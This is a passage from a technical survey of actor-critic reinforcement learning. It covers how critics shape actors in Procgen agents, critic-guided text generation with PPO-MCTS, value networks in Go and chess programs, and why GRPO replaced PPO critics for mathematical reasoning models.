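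Preferences of this kind can still be orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents with PPO to reach one coloured shape, or two in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects. They fitted a score to each object for each agent, and the scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents were still drawn to features of the first target after training on the second. An observer can recover a fairly coherent ranking from an actor's choices, but much of that ranking covers objects that the reward source never compared.

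## Procgen games and the information that moves from critic to actor

The CoinRun agent's actor and critic shared the layers that processed the screen image, yet the actor ran through the wall where the critic's forecast was highest. Sharing layers therefore does not make an actor follow its critic, but it does let the critic's training change the actor's weights directly, and those changes remain after the developer deletes the critic.

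Most of the evidence on this comes from Procgen, a set of 16 video games that includes a version of CoinRun. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed number of them, often 200, and test it on new ones.

### Shared and separate networks

A shared network has a trunk and two heads. The trunk turns the image into features, a list of numbers that summarises it. One head turns the features into action probabilities, and the other turns them into the critic's forecast. Training minimises a combined loss:

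total loss = actor loss + c × critic loss

where c is often 0.5. Every weight in the trunk moves to reduce the sum. In a stretch of a game where no action makes any difference, the actor's average update is zero, but the critic still has rewards to predict, and learning to predict them changes the trunk. The developer can later delete the critic's head, but the trunk keeps the features that the critic's loss helped to form.

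*A Reinforcement Learning Method to Navigate SMEFT Operator Space* (2026) notes that when the actor and critic are separate networks, the critic influences the actor through the advantages rather than through shared weights.

When the actor and critic share a network, the actor's features can come to include information that only the critic needs. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from the Procgen game Ninja. Two levels open with the same arrangement of objects, and the best action in both is to move right. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, so with a discount of 0.999 per step, the opening has a value of 9.76 in the short level and 9.51 in the long one. The short level has a black background and the long one a blue background. A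 critic can reduce its error by linking black to high value, and in a shared network that accidental link enters the features that the actor uses.

*Understanding RL Vision* describes similar overfitting in a CoinRun agent trained on only 100 levels. The agent's forecast rose smoothly, as if the network had memorised the number of steps remaining, and the features behind the forecast responded to irrelevant background objects. Two agents trained on 100 levels completed over 99.9% of those levels but less than 65% of new ones.

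Yet an actor may learn poorly without training signal from the critic. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found in *Phasic Policy Gradient* that PPO did much worse on Procgen when the actor and critic had separate networks. Raileanu and Fergus explain that the actor's updates are noisy and often carry little information, while the critic's loss is a steadier signal for learning to process images. They separated the networks but also trained the actor's network to predict advantages. Two openings that look different can have different values even when each action has the same advantage in both, so a network trained to predict advantages is less likely to memorise backgrounds.

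### What the features contain

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what actors and critics extract from the screen when they have separate networks. They used mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero if X and Y are independent. After training, they sampled 4,096 time steps from an agent's play on its training levels and estimated four quantities from the features Z. For PPO, the results relative to a shared network were:

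| Measure | What a high figure makes possible | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level identity, I(Z; L) | Telling which training level the agent is playing | −20% | +35% |
| Value, I(Z; V) | Predicting the reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Action taken, I((Z, Z′); A) | Inferring an action from the features before and after it | +23% | −48% |
| Consecutive states, I(Z; Z′) | Telling consecutive moments from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

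V here is the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect, rather than the critic's forecast of it.

Garcin and colleagues conclude that the actor specialises in information about actions, and the critic in information about value and how the game unfolds. Three of the four rows fit this description well, but the value row does not, because the actor's features gained almost as much value information as the critic's.

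The actor's lower I(Z; L), the information its features carry about level identity, should help it on new levels. Garcin and colleagues prove that the gap between an agent's average reward on training levels and on all levels is at most proportional to the square root of the actor's I(Z; L). If the actor's features carried no information about the level, there would be no gap.

Part of the difference between shared and separate networks may come from the training schedule. The separate actor made one pass over each batch of experience and the separate critic made nine, while the shared network made three. Fewer passes alone could cause the actor to memorize less about particular levels. The schedule may also explain why separate networks outperformed shared ones here but did so badly in Cobbe and colleagues' comparison. Network size is an unlikely explanation for the advantage here, since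 the separate design still outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

### Why an actor can do without value

Garcin and colleagues use an assembly line to explain why the two networks might need different features. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. A correct decision earns more reward than a mistake, and the episode ends early if the agent accepts a defective part.

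Suppose a correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns 0, and there is no discounting. An actor that makes no mistakes earns 1 from every part, so with five parts left, the value is 5 whether the current part is sound or defective.

The simplest features that support perfect decisions have two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject", while the simplest features that support perfect forecasts contain the number of parts left. Neither set can replace the other. An actor that received only the number of parts left could not tell whether the current part was defective, so its best option would be to reject everything, which keeps the episode going. A shared trunk with limited capacity may not have room for both sets.

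The two-state actor always meets the standard but contains no forecast of reward. An observer could still work out the rule that separates correct decisions from mistakes by watching the actor sort parts. That rule doesn't depend on the number of parts left, because the number is the same for both of the actor's options.

### Two explanations for the value information

The trained Procgen actors were not this economical. With separate networks, they had 37% more value information than a shared network, although no loss had trained them to predict value. The advantages were the only link between critic and actor. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations:

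- **Data collection.** The critic's influence on the updates leads the actor into situations where the screen carries more information about value. The actor's features then contain more of it even if the actor is no better at extracting it.
- **Transfer.** The advantages pass on some of the critic's knowledge, and the actor becomes better at extracting value from the same images.

To separate these, they divided the value information in the actor's features by the value information in the images it received:

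share extracted = I(Z; V) / I(O; V)

where O is the image and the result has a ceiling of 100%. Transfer should raise this share, while a change in the data alone need not.

The share was 89.3% (± 2) for the shared network and 90.1% (± 4) for the separate actor, which is not a significant difference. The images themselves contained more value information when the networks were separate. The increase was 36% by a rough calculation from the averages, which is nearly all of the actor's gain.

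In a second experiment, Garcin and colleagues changed only the critic, giving it an extra objective called MICo, which arranges features according to differences in value. In most cases the actor's images then carried more value information, but the share the actor extracted rose only to 93.9% (± 2), which again was not a significant change.

In this experiment, adding MICo to the critic generally made agents play worse, but their screen images still tended to carry more value information. This also counts against the simpler explanation that the extra information comes from better play. That explanation was plausible because the agents with separate networks did play better, and a skilled player gets more consistent results, which makes its future reward easier to predict from the screen.

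Garcin and colleagues say that the unchanged share "appears to disprove" transfer in PPO. It is good evidence against a large transfer of value information, but a small one could have gone undetected because the share was already near its ceiling and the margins of error were several points wide. Some caution is also warranted because changing the critic can evidently affect what the actor extracts. With MICo on the critic, the actor extracted 60.4% of the available information about level identity, up significantly from 52.3%, though the different data may be the cause here too.

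The critic's influence over data collection fits Chung and colleagues' finding that baselines change which actions an actor samples next. They saw this effect in multi-step tasks as well as in single choices. Garcin and colleagues also attribute the influence to the critic's role as a baseline, but their agents used λ = 0.95, so bootstrapping errors may have contributed.

The data an actor learns from can greatly affect its final performance. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) shrank the actors in simulated control tasks, in some cases to 1% of their original size. The small actors performed worse, and their critics' forecasts were too low. A full-sized actor also performed worse when it learned from data a small actor had collected, and its performance fell further as the collector got smaller. The training method normally used the lower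 of two critics' forecasts. Switching to the average or the higher forecast often restored much of the small actors' performance. This method trains the actor directly to choose actions with high forecasts, so the critic affected more than which data the actor collected.

### Distilling value into the actor

Phasic policy gradient (PPG), the method that Cobbe and colleagues introduced, transfers value information on purpose. This kind of deliberate transfer between networks is called distillation. PPG alternates between two phases:

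1. In the policy phase, separate actor and critic networks train with PPO for 32 rounds, and the software stores the images and the value targets.
2. In the auxiliary phase, an extra value head on the actor's network learns to predict the stored targets. A penalty discourages any change in the action probabilities.

The loss in the auxiliary phase is

value error + β × KL(old policy, new policy)

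where KL measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones and β sets the strength of the penalty. The extra head never helps to compute advantages. Its only purpose is to improve the actor's features, which remain after a developer removes it.

PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every Procgen game. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the top two teams for generalization in a 2020 Procgen competition used versions of PPG. These results seem surprising given the assembly-line example, in which value was useless to the actor and could encourage it to memorise levels. PPG actors did extract 75.5% of the available information about level identity, compared with 52.3% for PPO with separate networks.

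Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the data. Some value information is specific to a level, such as the background colour in Ninja, and some applies across levels, such as the danger of a nearby enemy. A PPG auxiliary phase uses 32 times as much experience as a PPO update, so accidental links are less likely to hold across all of it. When they varied the amount of experience, performance and the actor's value information improved only with large, varied batches. The increase in level information came mainly from the additional updates.

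*PPG Reloaded* (2023) also found that varied data and a strong enough penalty on changes to the policy mattered. With both, frequent distillation worked as well as infrequent distillation. Cobbe and colleagues had considered infrequent distillation critical because performance suffered when they ran the auxiliary phase too often.

Distillation is therefore most likely to help when the actor learns from images, the data cover many situations and the penalty preserves the actor's existing behavior. Cobbe and colleagues note that sharing features is often unnecessary when the input is simpler than an image.

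### What mutual information cannot show about use

A high I(Z; V) means that an observer could predict the agent's reward from its features, but the actor's choices may not depend on that information. Suppose the assembly-line actor's features recorded both "accept" or "reject" and the number of parts left, and its output layer ignored the number. The features would contain much information about value, but erasing the number would not change any decisions.

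PPG is close to an example of this. Its auxiliary phase adds value information to the actor's features while holding the action probabilities nearly constant, so the information can increase with almost no immediate effect on behaviour. Later policy phases may use the new features, but measuring I(Z; V) would not show whether they did.

In the original CoinRun levels, the end wall predicted reward as well as the coin did, so value information is not the same as the standard itself.

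Showing that the actor uses a feature requires an intervention. *Understanding RL Vision* edited the weights of a CoinRun network shared by the actor and critic to make it partly blind to obstacles called buzzsaws. The share of levels that the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. The actor was therefore using the network's buzzsaw detector, which also contributed to the critic's forecast. But the edit did not test whether the actor used the forecast itself. When the network briefly mistook the agent's own character for a buzzsaw, the forecast fell from 94% to 85% for one time step without affecting behaviour.

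Information that is easy to read from a network can have little influence on what the network does. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* reports that a simple readout of one agent's internal state identified, with 75.5% accuracy, which of three corridors its partner intended to take. Adding the corresponding signal to the agent's internal state during play slightly shifted its next action probabilities but did not change its longer-term behaviour. Garcin and colleagues did not make a comparable change to the value information in their actors, so their results don't show whether a Procgen actor uses that information to choose actions. The same question arises for value signals inside language models.

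## Text generators with the PPO critic put back

Returning the critic to a trained actor and seeing whether the output improves is a way to test how much the actor failed to learn from it. This is more direct than measuring the value information inside the actor, which does not show how much is missing. If the actor's probabilities already reflected everything in the critic's forecasts, the critic should add little. Liu and colleagues, who had observed that developers usually discard the critic after PPO, ran this test on language models. Their method, PPO-MCTS, uses the saved critic to guide the choice of every token without changing either network's weights.

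In one task, the model had to continue a negative opening with positive text. For the opening "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...", the actor's most probable next word was "bad", and the continuation stayed negative. With the critic's guidance, the most probable word became "person", and the continuation was positive.

### How the search chooses a token

MCTS stands for Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before committing to one. Each point in the tree is a partial text, and each branch adds a token. To choose a single token, the software runs between 10 and 50 simulations, depending on the task. A simulation has four steps:

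1. Select: starting from the current text, the software follows branches until it reaches a partial text that it has not yet examined. At each point it takes the token with the highest Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n). Q is the estimated value of the branch, p is the actor's probability for the token, N and n count earlier visits to the current point and to the branch, and c is a constant. The formula favours tokens with good forecasts, but also probable tokens that the search has seldom tried.
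2. Expand: the actor supplies its *k* most probable next tokens, which become new branches.
3. Evaluate: the critic forecasts the reward from the new partial text.
4. Back up: the software carries this forecast back along the path. It sets each branch's Q to the reward for that token (here, the penalty for drifting from the reference model) plus the average forecast beyond it, and adds one to the visit counts.

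After the last simulation, the software picks the next token according to how often the search visited each branch. It then repeats the process for the following token.

Standard tree search gives an untried branch a value of zero. A PPO critic's estimates can be in the tens, so the first branch tried could outscore all the others and stop the search from exploring them. Liu and colleagues therefore start each new branch at the critic's estimate for the text it extends. Without this change, the success rate on positive sentiment was at least 7 points lower.

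In at least three of the four tasks, the search did not use the reward source. It used the critic's forecast even for finished text, because Liu and colleagues assumed that a user would not have the reward source.

### Results on four tasks

| Task | Measure | Actor alone | Actor with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | Texts with the desired sentiment | 52.44% | 86.72% |
| Negative continuations | Texts with the desired sentiment | 65.28% | 91.09% |
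| Less toxic text | Average maximum toxicity | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Background facts for a question-answering model | That model's accuracy | 58.69% | 59.11% |
| Helpful and harmless chatbot | Average reward | 1.7176 | 1.7532 |

The sentiment and toxicity tasks used GPT-2 large, an older language model, and texts of at most 20 tokens. The toxicity figure is the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt, averaged over prompts. The chatbot was a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote up to 256 tokens. Its gain in reward was small, but its win rate with human judges was 5 percentage points higher.

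Human judges also compared the sentiment texts. When the target was positive, they found the guided text more positive in 49% of comparisons and the actor's own text more positive in 27%. But they more often found the actor's own text more relevant to the prompt, by 44% to 37% for positive targets and 50% to 30% for negative ones. The search improved the sentiment that the reward source measured but made the text somewhat less relevant, which the reward source did not measure.

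### Separating the critic from the search

The 34-point gain on positive sentiment comes partly from the critic's information and partly from search itself, which looks ahead and uses far more computation. Liu and colleagues' simple estimate is that 50 simulations per token make generation 100 times slower. Their other experiments on the same task help separate these effects.

| Method | Desired sentiment | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
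|---|---|---|
| Actor alone | 52.44% | 3.57 |
| Critic picks the best of 50 finished texts | 51.47% | 3.56 |
| Reward model picks the best of 50 finished texts | 72.16% | 3.58 |
| Critic picks each token, no tree | 62.47% | 4.94 |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.00% | 3.80 |
| Tree search with the critic | 86.72% | 3.42 |
| Actor with 4 times more PPO training | 75.50% | 3.87 |
| Actor with 9 times more PPO training | 86.34% | 4.12 |
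| Either longer-trained actor, with search | 96.16% | 3.72 and 3.82 |

Computation alone does not explain the gain. Letting the critic pick the best of 50 texts did not help, even though writing 50 texts of 20 tokens takes about as many calls to the actor as running 50 simulations for each of 20 tokens. This is weak evidence against the critic, because PPO trains it only on unfinished text and the test had it judge finished text. The reward model, which scores finished text, was much better at picking the best text.

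Using the reward model within the tree search instead of on finished texts added another 9 points, and replacing it with the critic added 6 more. The difference between the two evaluators was clearer in the chatbot results, where tree search with the reward model earned an average reward of 1.7004, less than the actor alone, even though the same reward model scored the results. A network that ranks complete answers correctly can be unreliable on partial ones. The critic did better because it predicted how this particular actor would finish an answer.

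The critic could not replace the actor, though. In the version without a tree, the software kept the actor's ten most probable tokens and chose among them using only the critic's forecasts. The text became much less fluent, and the average reward on the chatbot task fell to 0.8945, about half the average for the actor alone.

Some of the improvement may not need a critic. With one simulation and one branch per token, the search can only take the actor's most probable token, whatever the critic predicts. This produced the desired sentiment 64.06% of the time, compared with 52.44% for ordinary sampling, but the 25 texts for each prompt were nearly identical. Success rose steadily with more simulations and branches, to 79.00% with 10 of each and 86.72% with 50. At 50, the texts were almost as varied as those from ordinary sampling, so the critic and the tree were doing more than restricting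 the actor to its most probable tokens.

The longer training runs suggest that the actor could have learned most of this gain. Four times more PPO training did not match the search, and nine times more nearly did, with some loss of fluency. The original critic held information its actor had not learned, partly because training had stopped early. But search raised both longer-trained actors to 96.16%, so a gap between critic and actor remained even after much more training.

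### Why a critic can improve the actor it forecasts

A forecast of an actor's own success can improve that actor, as the two-choice example shows. Suppose the actor picks A 70% of the time, so its average reward is 0.7. A perfect critic forecasts 1 for the state after A and 0 for the state after B. Software that always takes the action with the higher forecast picks A every time and gets an average reward of 1. The critic contains no information about a better actor, but its forecasts rank the two states, and the actor's probabilities only partly reflect that ranking.

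Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, describe critic-guided choice as one step of policy improvement. With exact values of Q(s, a), always taking the action with the highest Q does at least as well from every state as the original actor. They also prove a weaker condition for imperfect selectors, which requires only that the selected actions have an average advantage of zero or more over the states the guided system visits.

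The theorem also shows the danger of choosing directly by a critic's forecasts. With the wrong forecasts in the two-choice example, 0.2 after A and 0.6 after B, the software would pick B every time, however well the actor had learned. PPO-MCTS reduces this danger by including the actor's probabilities in its formula, but Liu and colleagues warn that a tampered-with critic could lead the model to write harmful text it would not have written alone.

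Putting the critic back therefore changes the answer to whether the system evaluates in use. Replacing the critic with the reward model changed the text even though the actor stayed the same, much as changing the value of a bishop changes a chess program's moves. The combined system evaluates, and its choices depend on the result, but this does not show that the actor evaluates anything when it runs alone. The critic also makes the standard easier to study because it can score any partial text, though its scores mix what the reward source prefers with what the actor is able to finish.

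### Go and chess programs that keep the critic

Liu and colleagues' method follows the design of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which was the first to beat a professional player on a full-sized board. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network to choose moves and a value network to predict the winner when that policy played itself. They also used the value network as a baseline in a second round of policy training, which gave a small improvement. The finished program included the value network because its main purpose was to guide play.

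In AlphaGo the search also had access to the reward source. A fast, simple policy could play a position out to the end, where the rules of Go determined the winner. This allowed a cleaner comparison than text does. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the versions scored as follows with five seconds per move:

- policy network without search: 1,517
- search with the value network only: 2,177
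- search with played-out games only: 2,416
- search with both: 2,890

Look-ahead and final scores gave about 900 points without any critic, and the value network added about 470. The search took its move suggestions from a policy trained on human games, which worked better there than the stronger self-trained policy. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans consider a wider range of promising moves. The critic that worked best, however, predicted the results of the self-trained policy's games.

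AlphaGo's successors also play with their value network:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Search with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not reported | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The Go and chess ratings come from different tournaments and are not comparable. The first row is from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. AlphaGo Zero's training aims to move the results of search into the actor. After each search, it adjusts the policy's move probabilities towards the share of visits that each move received. The policy on its own was still rated more than 2,000 points below the full program. Much of this gap probably comes from calculations about the current position whose results no critic held in advance.

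The chess rows, from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), are better evidence about the information in the critic itself. A value network can choose moves without a deep search by scoring the position after each legal move. Used this way, AlphaZero's value network beat its policy network by 215 points and solved 82.0% of a set of chess puzzles, against 56.1% for the policy network. The value network still uses some extra computation in this comparison, since it has to score about 30 positions per move.

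Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches. Even with this direct training on an evaluator's output, the network reached only 2,299 without search, while the Stockfish setting that supplied its training data reached 2,711.

The critic can be wrong where the policy is right. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained AlphaZero on small games with known solutions. It played tic-tac-toe perfectly, yet in some positions the policy chose a winning move while the value network confidently predicted a loss. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. AlphaZero's loss does not require the two outputs to agree, and the search hides the disagreement. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent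 Behavior* (2023) describes the opposite weakness. AlphaZero plays considerably worse from its policy alone, because training only has to make the policy good enough to support a search.

### Value-guided generation since PPO-MCTS

In most later text generators with a critic, the critic is trained separately, after the actor is finished. The reward source need only mark complete answers, because the critic can learn the value of partial ones from those marks. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) show in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* that if a scorer learns to predict the final mark from every partial solution, its squared error is lowest when it gives each partial solution the average mark of the answers that continue it. If four training answers share an opening and three are correct, the best score for that opening is 0.75, which is its value.

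One such critic was tested on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. The actor alone succeeded in 11% of games, and spending more computation on a majority vote over 100 attempts raised this only to 11.7%. A search that used the critic to choose among 20 partial solutions at each step succeeded in 78.7%.

Competition mathematics gives a different balance. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter critic on 2.5 million reasoning traces and used it to choose among blocks of 4,096 tokens. Averaged over four competitions, the results for an actor of the same size were:

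| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 19.4% |
| Majority vote over 256 attempts | 39.7% |
| The same vote, weighted by the critic's scores | 43.2% |
| Search guided by the critic, then a weighted vote | 45.7% |

About three quarters of the total gain came from extra attempts and voting without the critic. To isolate the effect of the guidance, Wang and colleagues ran the same search but chose the blocks at random and used the critic only for the final vote. The guided search did better at every budget, so the critic's forecasts on unfinished reasoning were useful.

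That information was partly specific to one actor, the 1.5-billion-parameter model whose completions the critic had learned from. Guidance from this critic improved a 7-billion-parameter model by 5.9 points over majority voting, but a 14-billion-parameter model by only 1.4, though on a smaller budget. Wang and colleagues suspect that the largest model's reasoning was too unlike the critic's training data. Guidance can also create such a mismatch, since it leads the actor into text that it would rarely write alone. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) repeatedly refines its value function to close what it calls a distributional gap in earlier methods.

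The AlphaGo recipe has been hard to copy in full. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model, lists tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. Search with a pretrained value model could improve answers during use, but repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the model. The report attributes this to the huge number of possible token sequences and the difficulty of training a fine-grained value model. A critic from an ordinary PPO run may also be a weak guide to long reasoning. *TPPO* (2026) found that such critics correctly predicted whether the prospects of success would rise or fall over a stretch of text only about 51% of the time.

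Coarser choices may be easier to guide. *KARL* (2026) trains an agent that searches for information and answers questions, then trains a 4-billion-parameter value model on the finished agent's attempts. At each step the agent writes two candidates, such as two search queries, and the value model picks one. Bhandari and colleagues use no trained critic in their system for command-line tasks. One language model proposes four or eight actions, and a stronger, off-the-shelf model picks the one most likely to make progress. Accuracy rose by 5–10%. The selector was never trained to predict the first model's rewards, so this improvement is little evidence of what the first model failed to learn in training. The evaluation standard resides partly in the selector and partly in the instruction in its prompt.

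*Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the actor to evaluate its own solutions. The method works with GRPO and similar training methods that have no critic. While the model learns to solve problems, it also learns to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, using the marks that the reward source has already issued. During use, the model's solutions are put to a vote, each weighted by the probability the model assigns to "Yes". With 512 solutions per problem, accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 4% higher than for a model without this training that judged its own work in the same way.

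The deployed network can then evaluate answers by the training standard, but those evaluations affect its final answer only when the surrounding software requests them and counts the votes. The model also solved more problems on the first attempt, without voting. Learning to evaluate answers may have improved the features the model uses to solve problems, as distillation did for PPG actors, without the model computing an evaluation as it writes.

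## Mathematical reasoning with a PPO critic and with GRPO

Many developers of reasoning models now train them without a critic. If a critic gives the actor something that the reward source alone cannot, these models should lack it. How much they could lack depends on what a critic learns about mathematics problems, and recent measurements suggest that it often learns less than PPO needs.

### What critics learn about mathematics answers

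Researchers can check a critic's forecasts directly by having the language model continue the same half-written answer many times. If 90 of 200 continuations are correct, the value at that point is about 0.45.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, used continuations of this kind in training. They found that PPO's critics often gave imprecise forecasts and failed to tell promising steps from unproductive ones, so they dropped the critic and computed advantages from the success rates of extra continuations. This method outperformed PPO on two standard sets of mathematics problems, in as little as a third of the running time. But the extra continuations require more computation as answers get longer.

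Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked the critic in more detail in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with PPO on mathematics problems and stopped each of 64 answers at 19 points, from 5% to 95% of its length. At every point the actor wrote between 128 and 256 continuations. The success rate of these continuations often jumped or dropped between neighbouring points, while the critic's forecasts stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues call this value flattening, and found it in both correct and incorrect answers and at different stages of training.

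As training went on, the critic's average forecast over a whole answer became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even as its forecasts varied less within each answer. The forecasts indicated which answers were likely to succeed, but not which steps made success likely. This fits the earlier finding in *TPPO* that such critics barely beat chance at predicting changes within an answer.

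### Why a flat forecast can score well

Li and colleagues trained the critic on the final mark alone, so every token in an answer had the same target, R, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer of T tokens, with forecasts v₁ to v_T and an average forecast v̄, the squared error splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ(v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(v_t − v̄)²

The first part measures how far the average forecast is from the mark. The second is the variance of the forecasts within the answer, so it penalizes the critic whenever its forecast changes partway through, even if the change is correct.

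Suppose an actor solves a problem 20% of the time. In a quarter of its attempts, it finds a key step halfway through, and 80% of those attempts succeed. The attempts that miss the step all fail. An accurate critic forecasts 0.2 in the first half of an answer, then 0.8 or 0 in the second half, depending on whether the actor found the step. On an answer that finds the step and succeeds, the critic's mean squared error is 0.34, of which 0.25 is the squared gap between its average forecast and the outcome, and 0.09 is the variance of its forecasts. A critic that forecast 0.5 throughout this answer would have a lower error, 0.25.

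But the flat critic does worse overall. The first half of an answer looks the same whether or not the actor later finds the step, so a critic that never changes its forecast has to use one number for all these answers. The best number is 0.2, which gives an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the accurate critic. So with enough data and flexibility, a critic trained on final marks would still learn the sharp changes, and the variance penalty alone cannot explain why real critics are flat.

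Li and colleagues' other explanation is that neighbouring states in a text differ by only one token, so the critic represents them almost identically, and an update that corrects one forecast also moves the forecasts around it. Training probably also includes few half-written answers that appear twice with different endings, although these would be the clearest evidence of a turning point. The problem also occurs outside language models. In a maze game, where Li and colleagues could compare the critic's forecasts with the true values, the forecasts became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew and the training settings stayed the same.

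### Training the critic at fewer points

To fix this, Li and colleagues train the critic at only three points in each answer, at 30%, 60% and 90% of its length, and add a fourth at 95% for long answers. The critic still forecasts at every token, and the actor's training method stays the same. Compared with ordinary PPO, this reduced the error in the shape of the forecasts by 36% at the first point, 11% at the second and 21% at the third. The critic was trained at these same points, so the figures may overstate the method's benefit. The error across the whole answer also fell on six problems that they plotted.

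The actor's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests also rose, from 37.6% to 45.6%. Training at 16 or 64 points helped much less than training at three to eight. Three randomly placed points gave 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, even though random placement limits the variance penalty to three forecasts just as regular placement does. Good spacing, or reliable coverage of the end of the answer, therefore seems to matter more than the number of points.

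The critic served only as a baseline in these experiments, because λ was 1. As the two-choice example showed, a baseline cannot change the direction of the expected update. Li and colleagues note that a poor baseline can still distort the update from a finite batch and change which tokens reach PPO's limit on the size of an update. Their better critic thus helped the actor learn the checker's standard but did not supply a different one.

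### How GRPO replaces the critic

A completely flat critic would give one number for each answer, which a developer can get without training a network. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the actor write several answers to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after *DeepSeek-R1* demonstrated strong reasoning with GRPO. The developers' reasons were lower memory use, simpler software and critics' unreliable forecasts.

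The advantage of an answer with reward r is

(r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the actor writes four answers and the checker marks them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to all of its tokens, so it makes every token of the correct answer more probable, including any unnecessary steps, and every token of the wrong answers less probable, including any correct first steps. PPO-style clipping limits these changes.

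The average estimates how often the actor solves this problem, which is also what a critic should predict at the end of the prompt. The estimate is rough because four answers can only give 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the actor learns nothing from the group. For a problem the actor solves 5% of the time, all four attempts fail in 81% of groups. A critic can provide a correction from a single attempt because it doesn't need other answers for comparison.

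The evaluation standard lies in the checker, or in a reward model if the developer uses one, and the average only centres the marks. Marks of 11, 10, 10 and 10 would give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. If a faulty checker marked the correct answer 0 and the three wrong ones 1, the advantages would become −1.73 and 0.58, and GRPO would train the actor to give wrong answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. One correct answer among 16 has an advantage of about 3.87, more than twice that of one among four. This changes the relative weight of different problems but not the order of the answers to any one problem. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits the division, so one correct answer among four has an advantage of 0.75 and each incorrect answer has −0.25.

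### When a critic helps

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They used two simulated control tasks, mathematics problems and command-line tasks of up to 64 turns. Within each setting, both methods began with the same actor and used the same actor objective. The researchers varied the number of attempts per update and how heavily PPO relied on bootstrapping.

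They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment, c, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true gradient, so 1 means exactly the right direction. The noise scale, ν, is the variance of the update from a single attempt, divided by the squared length of the average update. With B attempts in a batch, the expected cosine is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the noise but cannot raise the cosine above c. The following made-up values show how this can reverse the ranking of the two methods:

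| Attempts per update | Bootstrapped critic (c = 0.8, ν = 100) | Group average (c = 1, ν = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1,600 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The critic's errors limit how closely PPO's average update can align with the true gradient, because bootstrapping carries them into the update however large the batch is. Wei and colleagues measured such a limit in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, using about two million attempts at the task to establish the true gradient. At every stage from update 500 onwards, PPO's average update was less well aligned with that gradient than GRPO's. PPO nevertheless had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

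The language models followed the expected pattern. On mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 attempts per update, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 and 4,096. On command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 and 512 attempts, and all methods scored within 0.6 points of each other with 2,048. The command-line results come from one training run per setting.

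GRPO overtook PPO most often when PPO bootstrapped heavily. In the version that bootstrapped most, the actual reward had a weight of about 0.00005 in the advantage at the start of a long answer, and the critic's intermediate forecasts had nearly all the rest. In the version that bootstrapped least, the reward's weight was 0.51, and GRPO usually did no better than tie with that version at large batch sizes. In the control tasks, removing this remaining bootstrapping made almost no difference. Most of the critic's benefit there came from its use as a baseline.

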